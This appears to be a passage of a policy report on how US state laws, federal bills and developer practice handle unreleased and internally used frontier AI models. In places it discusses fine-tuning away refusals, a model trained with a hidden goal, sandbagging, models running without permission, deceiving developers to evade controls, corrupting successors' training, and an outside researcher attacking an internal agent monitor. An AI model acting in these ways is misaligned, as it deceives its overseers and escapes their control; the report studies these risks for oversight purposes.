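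This exception is useful for safety. If outside testing counted as deployment, a developer would have to publish its risk assessment before the testers could contribute to it, and some developers would probably invite fewer testers. But the law doesn't limit how many third parties may receive a model this way or how long they may have it. A business that tries a new model in its own work and sends back comments is both using and evaluating it, and the developer is the first to decide which purpose is primary.

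Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview for defensive security work, which looks more like use than evaluation. The company published a system card anyway. Under SB 53, a system card can replace a separate transparency report if it contains the required information. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer can publish the report when it releases the model, and does not need the state to approve the report.

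### What California requires for internal use

Each large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including several about models that nobody outside the company can use. The developer must describe how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it assesses and manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also describe how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally".

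The developer chooses its own risk thresholds and safeguards, but it must comply with the framework it publishes, and the state's Attorney General can sue if it doesn't. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the minimum annual revenue for a developer to count as large, so bad publicity may worry a company more than the fine. A company could also reduce its exposure by promising less, though anyone could compare its weaker framework with those of its rivals.

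Large developers must send the California Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to the office. They are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. As Kwon and Casper point out, the office receives no underlying test data and has no independent way to check what a company writes.

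It is also unclear what the office could do about an alarming internal-use summary. SB 53 lets officials pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but it does not list these summaries among the reports they may share. The law gives the office no express power to order a company to stop using a model.

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. The only incident a developer must report before any harm occurs is a model deceiving the developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke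 that behaviour, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk.

If a thief copied the weights of an unreleased model, SB 53 would not require an incident report until the theft had led to an injury, and by then the weights could have spread widely. If a model broke into another company's servers during a test, the developer might not have to report it if nobody was hurt. The narrow definition spares the office many minor reports, but it also removes much of the early warning that incident reporting could provide.

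Employees may notice a problem long before a report is due. SB 53 forbids developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. This protection applies even when the dangerous activity is legal. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and share the reports with directors every quarter.

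These protections cover only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and sees something worrying might not qualify. That engineer would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report illegal conduct.

### When internal use becomes "extensive"

SB 53 does not define "extensively". Kwon and Casper ask whether it depends on how long staff use a model, how much they use it, how deeply it connects to other systems or how much the company relies on its output. These measures can conflict. Twenty researchers who direct thousands of automated agents are a small group of users, but their model may do more work than a chatbot that every employee opens once a week.

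There may also be no clear moment to hold the review. A team tries a model on a few experiments, gives it access to the company's code, and weeks later finds that the team can't easily work without the model. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes and connects to new tools every day through February. By March its abilities may have changed a lot, even though no single change met the company's own standard for a new disclosure.

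They describe extensive use as the threshold that triggers regulatory obligations, which makes the problem seem larger than it is. SB 53 mentions extensive use only in the framework topic on reviews. The requirements to assess and manage the risks of internal use and to submit quarterly summaries have no such qualifier. A company that used a model lightly could therefore skip the review but would still have to send the state a summary of any risk assessment it had made.

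The missing definition matters most for timing, because SB 53 ties only the review, among these duties, to the decision to begin wide use. A period of internal use as short as Anthropic's six weeks with Mythos Preview can fall entirely between two quarterly summaries, so the state could learn of the use only after it had changed or ended.

A fixed number of users or hours would be easy to check, but it would soon be out of date, and a company could stay just below it. The developer's framework could define "extensively" instead, and the Attorney General could then hold the company to that definition. But SB 53 does not require the developer to include one, and "extensively" is not among the terms that the Department of Technology must review each year.

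### How New York and Illinois differ

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original provisions, which early analysts had described, with new ones close to California's. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three states' laws use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue.

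| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for the public transparency report | A third party gets the model, unless mainly to develop or evaluate it | Same as California | Same, but the exception also covers "researching" the model |
| Duties on internal use | Framework; risk summaries every three months or on the developer's own schedule | Same, but the state must agree to a different schedule | Same as New York, plus a yearly outside audit |
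| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Exception for research bodies | None | Universities' academic research; the Empire AI consortium | None |
| Time to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Time to report an imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Special whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

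New York's exception for research bodies covers accredited universities in the state and Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing power for research, but not company laboratories. California and Illinois have no such exception, but few universities could afford to train a model above the computing threshold, so the difference probably has little practical effect.

Registration is a more important change. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without first filing a statement that names its owners and contacts. Officials will then know which companies to question before they release anything. But the statement does not have to list a company's models, and the penalty for failing to file is only $1,000 a day.

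New York's office may also pass internal-use summaries to other government bodies, which the California law does not expressly allow. It can issue regulations to implement the Act, so it could define "extensively" without waiting for the legislature. But New York's law has no whistleblower section, so the office will depend more on what companies choose to put in their summaries.

Illinois goes furthest towards independent checking. From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor with expertise in frontier model safety and no financial interest in the company. The auditor can see whatever it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, and must assess the company's internal controls. The company then publishes the report with redactions. The auditor decides whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass while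 using a dangerous model. Even so, someone outside the company will have examined how it handles unreleased models, which neither of the other states requires.

Illinois and California's SB 53 both require an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a comparison by an American law firm, describes this as an Illinois addition. Illinois does add protection for any employee, whatever their job, who reports a violation of its Act in good faith.

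Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, because developers release their best models across the whole country. This argument is persuasive for released models but less so for internal ones. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A company would lose many customers by withholding a product from New York, but it could easily keep an unreleased model out of its New York office.

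Supporters of this approach think detailed rules would fall behind the technology. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for that reason. The argument is stronger for public reports, which researchers and rivals can check against the released model, than for a confidential summary of a model that no outsider has seen.

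### A federal bill to test frontier models

On 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would require developers of models above the same computing threshold to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The programme would test models for signs of scheming, loss of control and use as a weapon, and the department could demand a model's code, training data and weights.

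A developer that did not take part could not deploy its model. The bill defines deployment as giving access to a model "outside the custody of the developer", so the ban would not stop a company from using the model itself. Kwon and Casper conclude that the bill could not be enforced against a purely internal model. But the penalty clause also covers the duty to take part, which applies to developers whether or not they release anything. A company that refused to take part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

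An internal model could still escape oversight under the bill in two ways. First, the duty applies to models for use in interstate or foreign commerce, and a company might argue that private research is not commerce, although Kwon and Casper think it arguably is. Second, the department might not find out that the model exists. The bill has no register of developers, but New York and Illinois must publish the names of those that file with them, so federal officials could start from those lists.

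The sponsors present the programme as a way to collect evidence before Congress decides on permanent rules. The department would have to recommend a system of federal oversight within 360 days and update its plan every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a commentary on the bill, objects that compulsory disclosure backed by fines would create a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation. The commentary also notes that the bill provides no new money. This is a serious weakness, given that most financial regulators underestimated the cost of supervising much simpler tests.

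The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a page that tracks the bill, listed no further action by June 2026.

### Bills that would waive rules for AI tests

The chair of that committee, Republican senator Ted Cruz, has his own bill, the SANDBOX Act, which would let companies apply for waivers from federal regulations to test AI products. Kraus (2026) explains in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* that the agency responsible for a rule would review each application and consider how the company planned to reduce foreseeable risks. If the agency refused, the company could appeal to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which would make the final decision. A waiver would last up to two years and could be renewed up to four times, for a maximum of ten years.

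The SANDBOX Act would create a supervised exemption, with some features that worked well in finance. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules*, firms would have to describe the expected benefits and risks, disclose publicly that they were in the sandbox, and notify regulators within 72 hours if harm occurred. A draft quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Draft bill from Ted Cruz would establish a federal AI sandbox* (2025) covered "artificial intelligence development methods" as well as products, so research inside a company could qualify too.

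Cruz argues that the United States must stay ahead of China and that slow regulation would hold it back. In support of the bill, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* cites Utah's sandbox and the spread of financial sandboxes abroad. The chip designer Arm, one of the companies the committee quotes in *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz’s AI Policy Framework*, expects a transparent waiver process to reduce uncertainty. Kraus argues that some old rules don't fit, a point Cruz does not emphasise. Many transport regulations, for instance, assume a human driver.

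An advocacy group quoted in Biometric Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight* objects that the White House could overrule any agency, and that a waiver would take effect automatically if the agency did not act within 90 days. Automatic approval is hard to defend for a risky test, because the exemption would take effect even if a busy agency simply missed the deadline, and its staff might know little about the test when it began. The ten-year limit also leaves room for repeated renewals like those that kept Canadian crypto platforms on temporary relief.

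Cruz replies that a sandbox is "not a free pass". Kraus notes that the SANDBOX Act could not waive federal statutes or state laws, or remove a consumer's right to sue under existing law. It would therefore not affect SB 53. Businesses have asked the government to relax rules on matters such as explaining credit refusals and managing banks' models. No federal regulation covers the internal use of frontier models, so the bill would add little to the oversight gap for now. It would matter more if Congress passed the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and an agency then wrote detailed safety rules, because the sandbox could waive those rules but not the statute behind them. LegisLetter's *S. 2750* showed the SANDBOX Act still in committee in May 2026.

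A narrower proposal from July 2025, the Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act, would let banks and other regulated financial firms propose AI tests to their regulators, along with an alternative way of complying with the applicable rules. Its supporters want firms to try new tools without risking enforcement for each experiment. The bill concerns the use of AI in financial services, so it would have little effect on how a frontier developer handles an unreleased model.

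### Whether Congress will override the states

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts, or overrides, it. Kraus records several attempts to restrict state AI laws. In the summer of 2025, Congress considered barring states from enforcing certain AI laws for ten years, and supporters later failed to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill. President Trump then issued an executive order telling federal agencies to rein in state laws that could hold back AI innovation.

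An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and New York and Illinois both completed their laws after this order was issued. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) still described the federal government as grappling with similar questions. Developers have a reasonable case for one national law, since they now face three agencies, two reporting deadlines and an audit requirement in only one state. The states have partly anticipated a national law. All three state laws let a developer satisfy at least the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard, if officials approve one, and Illinois will accept only a standard that also requires outside audits.

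The effect on unreleased models would depend on what replaced the state laws. A federal law that applied only on release would spare companies the duplication, but it would also end the confidential summaries, the registers and the Illinois audit. Those are the main ways American officials learn about a model that stays inside the company.

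## Building dangerous capabilities in order to study them

A developer sometimes has to make a model more harmful to find out how much harm it could do. It may remove the model's refusals, train it further in a dangerous subject or teach it to deceive people. The American state laws treat this work much like any other internal use, although the developer can end up with a model more dangerous than any it plans to sell.

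### Why developers do it

Released models usually refuse to help with weapons or break-ins. But users find ways around refusals, and anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can train the refusals away. Testing only the released version can therefore underestimate what a determined attacker could do with it. Developers measure this worst case with helpful-only models, which lack these refusals. They also need such models to test safeguards like output filters, because a filter has nothing to catch if the model refuses every dangerous request.

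Some researchers train models to misbehave so that they can test detection methods against a known answer. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model a concealed goal and asked four teams to identify it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could question the model but not examine its weights or training data, failed. A government inspector who could only question a model would have the same difficulty.

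Training can give a model a dangerous capability it lacked, while removing refusals or adding better tools can reveal one it already had. A developer can also discover one by accident, for instance when a model trained to write better code turns out to be good at breaking into software. The difference between creating and revealing a capability matters for exemptions because forbidding an experiment prevents the danger only if the experiment would have created it. If the experiment would only have revealed the capability, forbidding it leaves the model just as capable and means its developer knows less about it.

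### OpenAI's worst-case study of 2025

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models with downloadable weights. A company can't withdraw such a model once people have copied it, so before the release OpenAI tried to find out what an attacker could turn it into. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the test. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own training methods, they taught the larger model to stop refusing unsafe requests, and its refusals fell to nearly zero with no loss of general ability. They then used those methods to train versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

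They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's own biology tests, by a single point. It generally outperformed the other open-weight models, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, but often by a small margin. In cybersecurity, no version of gpt-oss outperformed o3, and every model scored zero on simulated computer networks unless the testers gave it hints.

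Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding a web browser. The public version scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored higher than human experts. The study therefore mostly revealed knowledge that the model already had or could look up.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but would not significantly advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. The company did not publish the altered weights and described the training only in outline. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model had not reached the High level.

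The study was a much harder test than asking a model dangerous questions and counting refusals, but it could still have missed the worst case because the training data was limited and the tools were simple. The researchers also did not alter the rival models in the same way, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with those. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran outside tests and found the altered model about as capable as o3. But the committee that reviewed the results belonged to the company that wanted to release the model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that comparing each model with its predecessors could let a series of releases each add a little risk until the total is severe.

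The findings are now out of date. In August 2025, OpenAI judged every model it had evaluated to be well below the High level in cybersecurity. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was skilled at breaking into software. The same kind of training on a 2026 frontier model could produce a model far more dangerous than one that scores zero on a practice network.

Developers still make altered versions of their models for testing, including a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview. They also look for dangerous capabilities in unreleased models. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they test whether their models can break cryptography before releasing them, to learn what the models can do and to give defenders time to act.

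### When the results are sensitive

The results of such tests can affect security even if the company never releases the model. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which protects data with hard mathematical problems about grids of points in many dimensions. Two US standards designed to resist future quantum computers, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on it. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reported that unreleased Claude models produced the research as part of the company's effort to test its systems' capabilities. One paper describes a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems.

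Anthropic had shared the results with the US government and independent cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before publication. Several of the cryptographers belonged to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 specialists from universities and industry. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) came out on the same day as the papers. It found that the attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even against the weakest versions of the two standards, making it much slower than known attacks. The panel expected improvements to the attack soon but could not say whether they would ever threaten real systems.

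So qualified outsiders examined the results before the public saw them, but Anthropic chose when to tell these outsiders, and none of them could block publication. CIRG also urged AI companies to report which systems their models had failed to break and how much effort went into the attempts. Readers need to know the effort to judge whether a failed attack is good evidence of security.

The two-week embargo did not hold well. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that rumours spread throughout the embargo, including false claims that someone had broken RSA, a widely used form of encryption. In *Now It Can Be Told*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) says that one of the people Anthropic had briefed posted a scrambled version of the main paper's title to prove that he knew it. Someone else then used AI models to guess the title.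 Aaronson asked why Anthropic had not published once the rumours began, since the attack posed no imminent danger.

Another discovery is more serious, and its details are still secret. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, again while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to make public and when. The *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*, issued by the three American security bodies on 2 December, confirmed that the discoveries affect cryptography in current use but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026) reported that Britain's cyber security agency heard about the discovery from its American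 partner through classified channels.

None of these bodies has named the affected algorithms. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, warns that this silence could push organisations into rushed and expensive upgrades. He also points out that the National Security Agency (NSA) breaks codes as well as protecting them, and argues that people outside the intelligence agencies should have a say in whether a weakness stays secret. There is no evidence that the NSA wanted to exploit these weaknesses, and it publicly urged operators of sensitive government networks to replace vulnerable systems faster. But an agency that learns of a dangerous result may have its own interests in how that result is handled.

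### Where harm could arise before release

Theft is the clearest danger, because a thief who copied a helpful-only model would get its abilities without the safeguards of the public version. California's SB 53 aims at the resulting risks, but it requires developers to report a theft only after it has led to death or injury, and no other rule ensures that officials hear of it in time. The answer to all three questions in the test for an oversight gap is therefore yes. In the EU, the Code of Practice's reporting duty narrows this gap for signatories, but only if the AI Act covers the unreleased model.

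Accidental access raises the same legal problem. An engineer might connect the wrong version of a model to a product, or give a contractor more access than intended. The gap is usually smaller than with theft, because the model is still on the company's servers and staff can cut off access. Cutting off access doesn't help if someone has already copied the weights or obtained dangerous instructions.

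Staff can also misuse a model that their employer has given them. Kwon and Casper note that an employee with the right permissions could direct an internal system towards harmful goals, on purpose or through badly written instructions. A helpful-only model would be less likely to refuse. California's duties on internal use already apply here, so the answer to the second question is mostly no. If officials learn too little or too late, the cause is a weak reporting duty rather than an exemption.

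Publishing a model's weights and publishing research findings need separate analysis. A developer that posts weights online has released the model, so release duties apply. A paper about a mathematical attack could help criminals who never use the model. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by what a model itself contributes, so the law probably does not aim at this danger. The omission would then lie in the law's scope rather than in a testing exemption. The EU's research exemption expressly includes a scientific model's output.

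The secret cryptographic discoveries show that oversight can depend on whether a company chooses to disclose what it finds. SB 53 would probably not have required Anthropic or OpenAI to report them as incidents, because nobody had been hurt and no model had deceived its developer. The government learned of them in time to act because the companies came forward.

### How freely developers should be able to test

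One argument for a broad exemption is that this research depends on trying many variations. OpenAI's team tried several kinds of training and several ways of running the model, and most made little difference. If each altered version had needed a permit, the team would probably have tried fewer, and its estimate of the worst case would have been less reliable. SB 53 partly reflects this argument, since it does not count a successful experiment with a deceptive model as an incident.

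Strict rules could also discourage testing. If a company takes on new duties only when it discovers a dangerous capability, the company that tests least has the lightest burden. The rules would most affect the people trying to find the danger before an attacker does. Anthropic and OpenAI make a similar point about cryptography, where the weaknesses "have always existed" and American companies are not the only ones with capable models. A ban on looking for these weaknesses would have left them for someone else to find.

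These arguments are strong against requiring approval for each experiment, but much weaker against conditions on how a company stores a dangerous model, who can use it and when it must tell an outside body what it found. Researchers can still run tests on a locked-down server, which a frontier developer can afford. Notification is harder to get right because it could discourage companies from looking for dangerous capabilities, unless the law also requires them to test. The lattice episode also shows that each additional person who knows a result may leak it. A short report to a few officials would be less likely to leak than a wide briefing.

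The main reason to attach conditions to an exemption is that the developer otherwise judges its own work. OpenAI's internal group decided whether gpt-oss was safe enough to release, and Anthropic decided when cryptographers should see its results. Both companies published a good deal about what they had done. A competitor under more commercial pressure might store a helpful-only model carelessly or keep an alarming result to itself, and under a broad exemption it would not have to tell anyone outside the company.

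### The comparison with risky biological research

Biologists have argued for years about gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it. President Trump's executive order of 5 May 2025, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, directed agencies to stop funding dangerous work of this kind in countries of concern such as China. It also called for suspending federally funded work of this kind in the United States, at least until officials had revised or replaced the 2024 oversight policy. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years.

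The order covers research that could have serious consequences for society and that seeks "or achieves" certain results, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. It therefore includes results produced by accident, an approach that would transfer well to AI. By contrast, the EU's exemption for scientific research depends on a developer's purpose, so it works poorly for capabilities that nobody intended to create.

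The order is enforced mainly through conditions on federal grants, which universities depend on. Such conditions would be much less useful for frontier developers, which rely mostly on investors and customers. Because grant conditions do not reach private research, the order called for officials to produce a strategy to govern and track it, and to propose legislation where they lacked the power to do so.

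Pathogens and AI models also spread differently. A pathogen can spread from one infected person without any help, whereas a stolen model needs powerful computers to run on. But a thief can copy a model's weights perfectly and send them anywhere, and nothing equivalent to a quarantine or vaccine would contain the copies.

The analogy with virus research is weakest on what a pause would achieve. If biologists don't run an experiment to enhance a virus, the enhanced virus usually won't exist. The same is true of an AI experiment that trains a new dangerous skill into a model. But much of the gain in OpenAI's biology tests came from removing refusals, and the cryptographic weaknesses were there before any model found them. Pausing that kind of testing would leave the capabilities in models that companies continue to train and sell.

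## Research models that do a company's everyday work

Developers build few frontier models purely to study them. While staff are testing a model, they may also be using it to write software, prepare training data and run experiments. A few months later they may depend on it, even though the company has not released it and still calls it research. No AI law in force clearly defines when such a model stops being an experiment.

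### From experiment to infrastructure

At first, a handful of researchers ask a new model questions and run standard tests on it. The model can't access anything important, and nobody relies on its answers. The company then lets more staff use it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview after a 24-hour review, and they try it on their own tasks.

The company then gives the model permissions. Kwon and Casper list several that a company might give an internal model but not a customer's chatbot, such as reading private code, changing experimental code, starting training runs and directing other AI systems. If a model can only answer questions, its mistakes do no damage until a person acts on them, but one that can change code or start a training run can do damage directly, and its mistakes may end up in the next model.

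A company often comes to rely on a research model without anyone deciding that it should. Engineers stop writing routine code by hand, and a team plans its next project assuming the model will do half the work. Switching the model off would then delay the company's products, which gives the company a reason to keep it running even if a test result is worrying.

A company may give an internal model more permissions before it gives more staff access to it. A team of ten, for example, might let a model start training runs while nobody else at the company can use it. Different people may also make these decisions at different times. One manager adds a tool, another lets the model merge small changes without review, and neither would describe this as deploying a model. A public product has a launch date, partly because customers need a stable version. Staff can manage without a stable version,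 so a company can keep retraining an internal model and split it into variants for different teams.

An internal model can be a working tool and a test subject at the same time. When it writes code for its successor, it saves engineers time, and researchers can study its mistakes. A lawyer could plausibly argue that its deployment began when staff first got access to it, when it was first allowed to change code, or when the company could no longer easily do without it.

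### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese news item on the company's stock market filing. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

The amount of code written is a rough measure of who does the research, because a long routine file counts for more than a short change that took a week of thought. The percentages are also hard to compare over time. Kwon and Casper record that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the share at about 90% in 2025, but a 2026 headline in The Next Web read *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company probably counted different things each time.

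Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from 1% in March, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). AI worked with people on more than 90% of the research, but none of the work was fully autonomous. About 30,000 AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, were active on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

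AI seems to speed up research less than these numbers suggest. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) says staff reported that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive on average. Yet in August Anthropic judged that its research was moving less than twice as fast as it would without AI, according to a report in the Chinese business press, *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026). Both estimates could be right, since someone who writes code four times faster still has to wait for experiments to finish.

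Anthropic also tests its models on 449 real problems from its own research and development. Its best model in August solved 62.8% of them, and the company thinks a system that could fully replace its technical staff would need to solve at least 85%.

Less is public about other developers. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that its researchers used its coding tool, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex versions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has set a goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. So the practice extends beyond Anthropic, but nobody outside the companies can compare its scale across them.

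### Released and unreleased models

The 90% and 26% figures don't show how much of the work unreleased models did. That share matters for oversight because customers and independent researchers can test a released model, and its release brings public reporting duties in California. If staff write all their code with a model anyone can buy, outsiders at least know roughly what it can do.

In February 2026, Anthropic said its most capable model, and the one its staff used most, was Claude Opus 4.6, which was also available to the public. By August, this was no longer the case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) described an unreleased model, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than the company's best released model, Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used both models "heavily" for coding, generating data and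 tasks carried out by agents, and the company had no plans to release Model 2.

Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the report, the blogger thezvi suggests that Model 2 could be too specialised for customers, too dangerous to release, or helpful to competitors if released.

Other models reach the public after a delay. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, reported that in August 2025 OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition but was not due for release for months. *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues, describes weeks or months of internal use as normal.

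On 26 March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that a data leak had revealed the existence of Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic's staff had already had access to it for 30 days, and the company did not publish the model's safety document until 12 days after the report.

These cases are too few, and too dependent on what companies chose to reveal, to show whether the delay is growing. But caution about release can lengthen it. Axios reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyberattack abilities. Such a delay protects the public from misuse, but it also prolongs the period in which outsiders know least about the model.

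Charnock and colleagues think the distinction between released and unreleased models doesn't account for all of the danger. They define internal deployment by the tasks a model performs, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the systems a company uses to build models. Their definition includes released models because a model that anyone can buy may have unusual permissions inside the company that made it.

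Their definition is better for finding where an AI system could do the most damage. Kwon and Casper's narrower definition is more useful for judging exemptions, because it covers only the models that are not subject to duties tied to release.

### Where the rules fall short

Kwon and Casper find three weaknesses in the EU's rules, the California and New York laws and the proposed federal act. They attribute these weaknesses to an assumption taken from product regulation, that a company finishes developing a product before people use it and that the danger comes from use outside the company.

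One criticism is that the laws' scope is unclear. This applies more strongly to the EU, where it is unsettled whether the law covers internal use, than to California and New York, whose laws expressly cover it and leave only some terms undefined.

Their second criticism is that companies assess models at fixed moments while the models keep changing. Suppose a company promises a new assessment whenever a change raises a model's score on an internal test by ten points. Fine-tuning on the company's own code raises the score by four points, a new search tool by three, and letting the model work for longer by five. No single change required a new assessment, but the model now scores twelve points higher, which is about how far Model 2 was ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's research problems.

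The promise works if the company compares each version with the last one it assessed, because the third change then triggers a review. If it compares each version only with the one before, small changes can add up indefinitely without triggering one. California requires a developer to explain how it decides that a model has changed enough to need new disclosures, but lets the developer set the standard.

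The most important change to a model also may not show up in its test score. If a company lets a model merge code without human review, the model can do more damage, but its score stays the same. The same is true if the company lets it direct other models, since a group of models may behave in ways that none of them did when tested alone. Quarterly reports to the two states limit how long such changes can go unreported, but only if the summary describes the model as it is now, including its permissions.

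The third weakness is that regulators depend on what companies tell them. A public product draws complaints, independent tests and press coverage even if its maker doesn't cooperate, but a purely internal model draws none of these. Kwon and Casper see the problem as circular, since a regulator must know that a model exists before it can demand details.

This seems the most serious of the three, because a regulator that knew what was happening could partly make up for the other two. The public depends on the developer for this information. It knows about Model 2 because Anthropic described it, and thezvi credits the company with disclosing a lot that it did not have to. But the report, published on 14 August, covered events only up to 15 July, so outsiders learned of them at least a month late.

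Developers also find it increasingly hard to assess their own models. Anthropic wrote that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in its assessments of earlier models, because its most concrete tests no longer captured increases in ability. The problem had already appeared with Opus 4.6. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic had based its judgement of that model's abilities mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. METR could compare that judgement with what it had learned from the model's public use, which is impossible for a model used only inside the company.

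### What could go wrong out of sight

Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways unseen internal use of AI could cause harm. In the first, a company uses a misaligned model, one that behaves in ways its developers did not intend, to help build the next model. The new model could inherit the fault, and people would have less and less time to find it as AI speeds up the research. In the second, the output of a very capable automated workforce gives a small group inside a company great economic or political power before anyone outside realises.

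The first scenario requires a model with access to the right systems, which is easier to imagine given the permissions that companies now grant. Charnock and colleagues mention a model that distorts safety research, puts exploitable weaknesses into code or corrupts its successor's training data. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic examined similar dangers, including a model that deliberately does poor work ("sandbagging") or keeps running inside the company without permission.

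Ordinary safety tests may miss such behaviour, because the damage could be spread across thousands of slightly worse decisions over months of research. If the model also reviews the code or grades the experiments, it may approve its own mistakes.

Stix and colleagues describe two scenarios, and there is no public evidence that either has happened. In August Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, and cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that assessment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but relied solely on the company's own report. Another METR researcher, David Rein, had more access. According to Charnock and colleagues, he spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its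 internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

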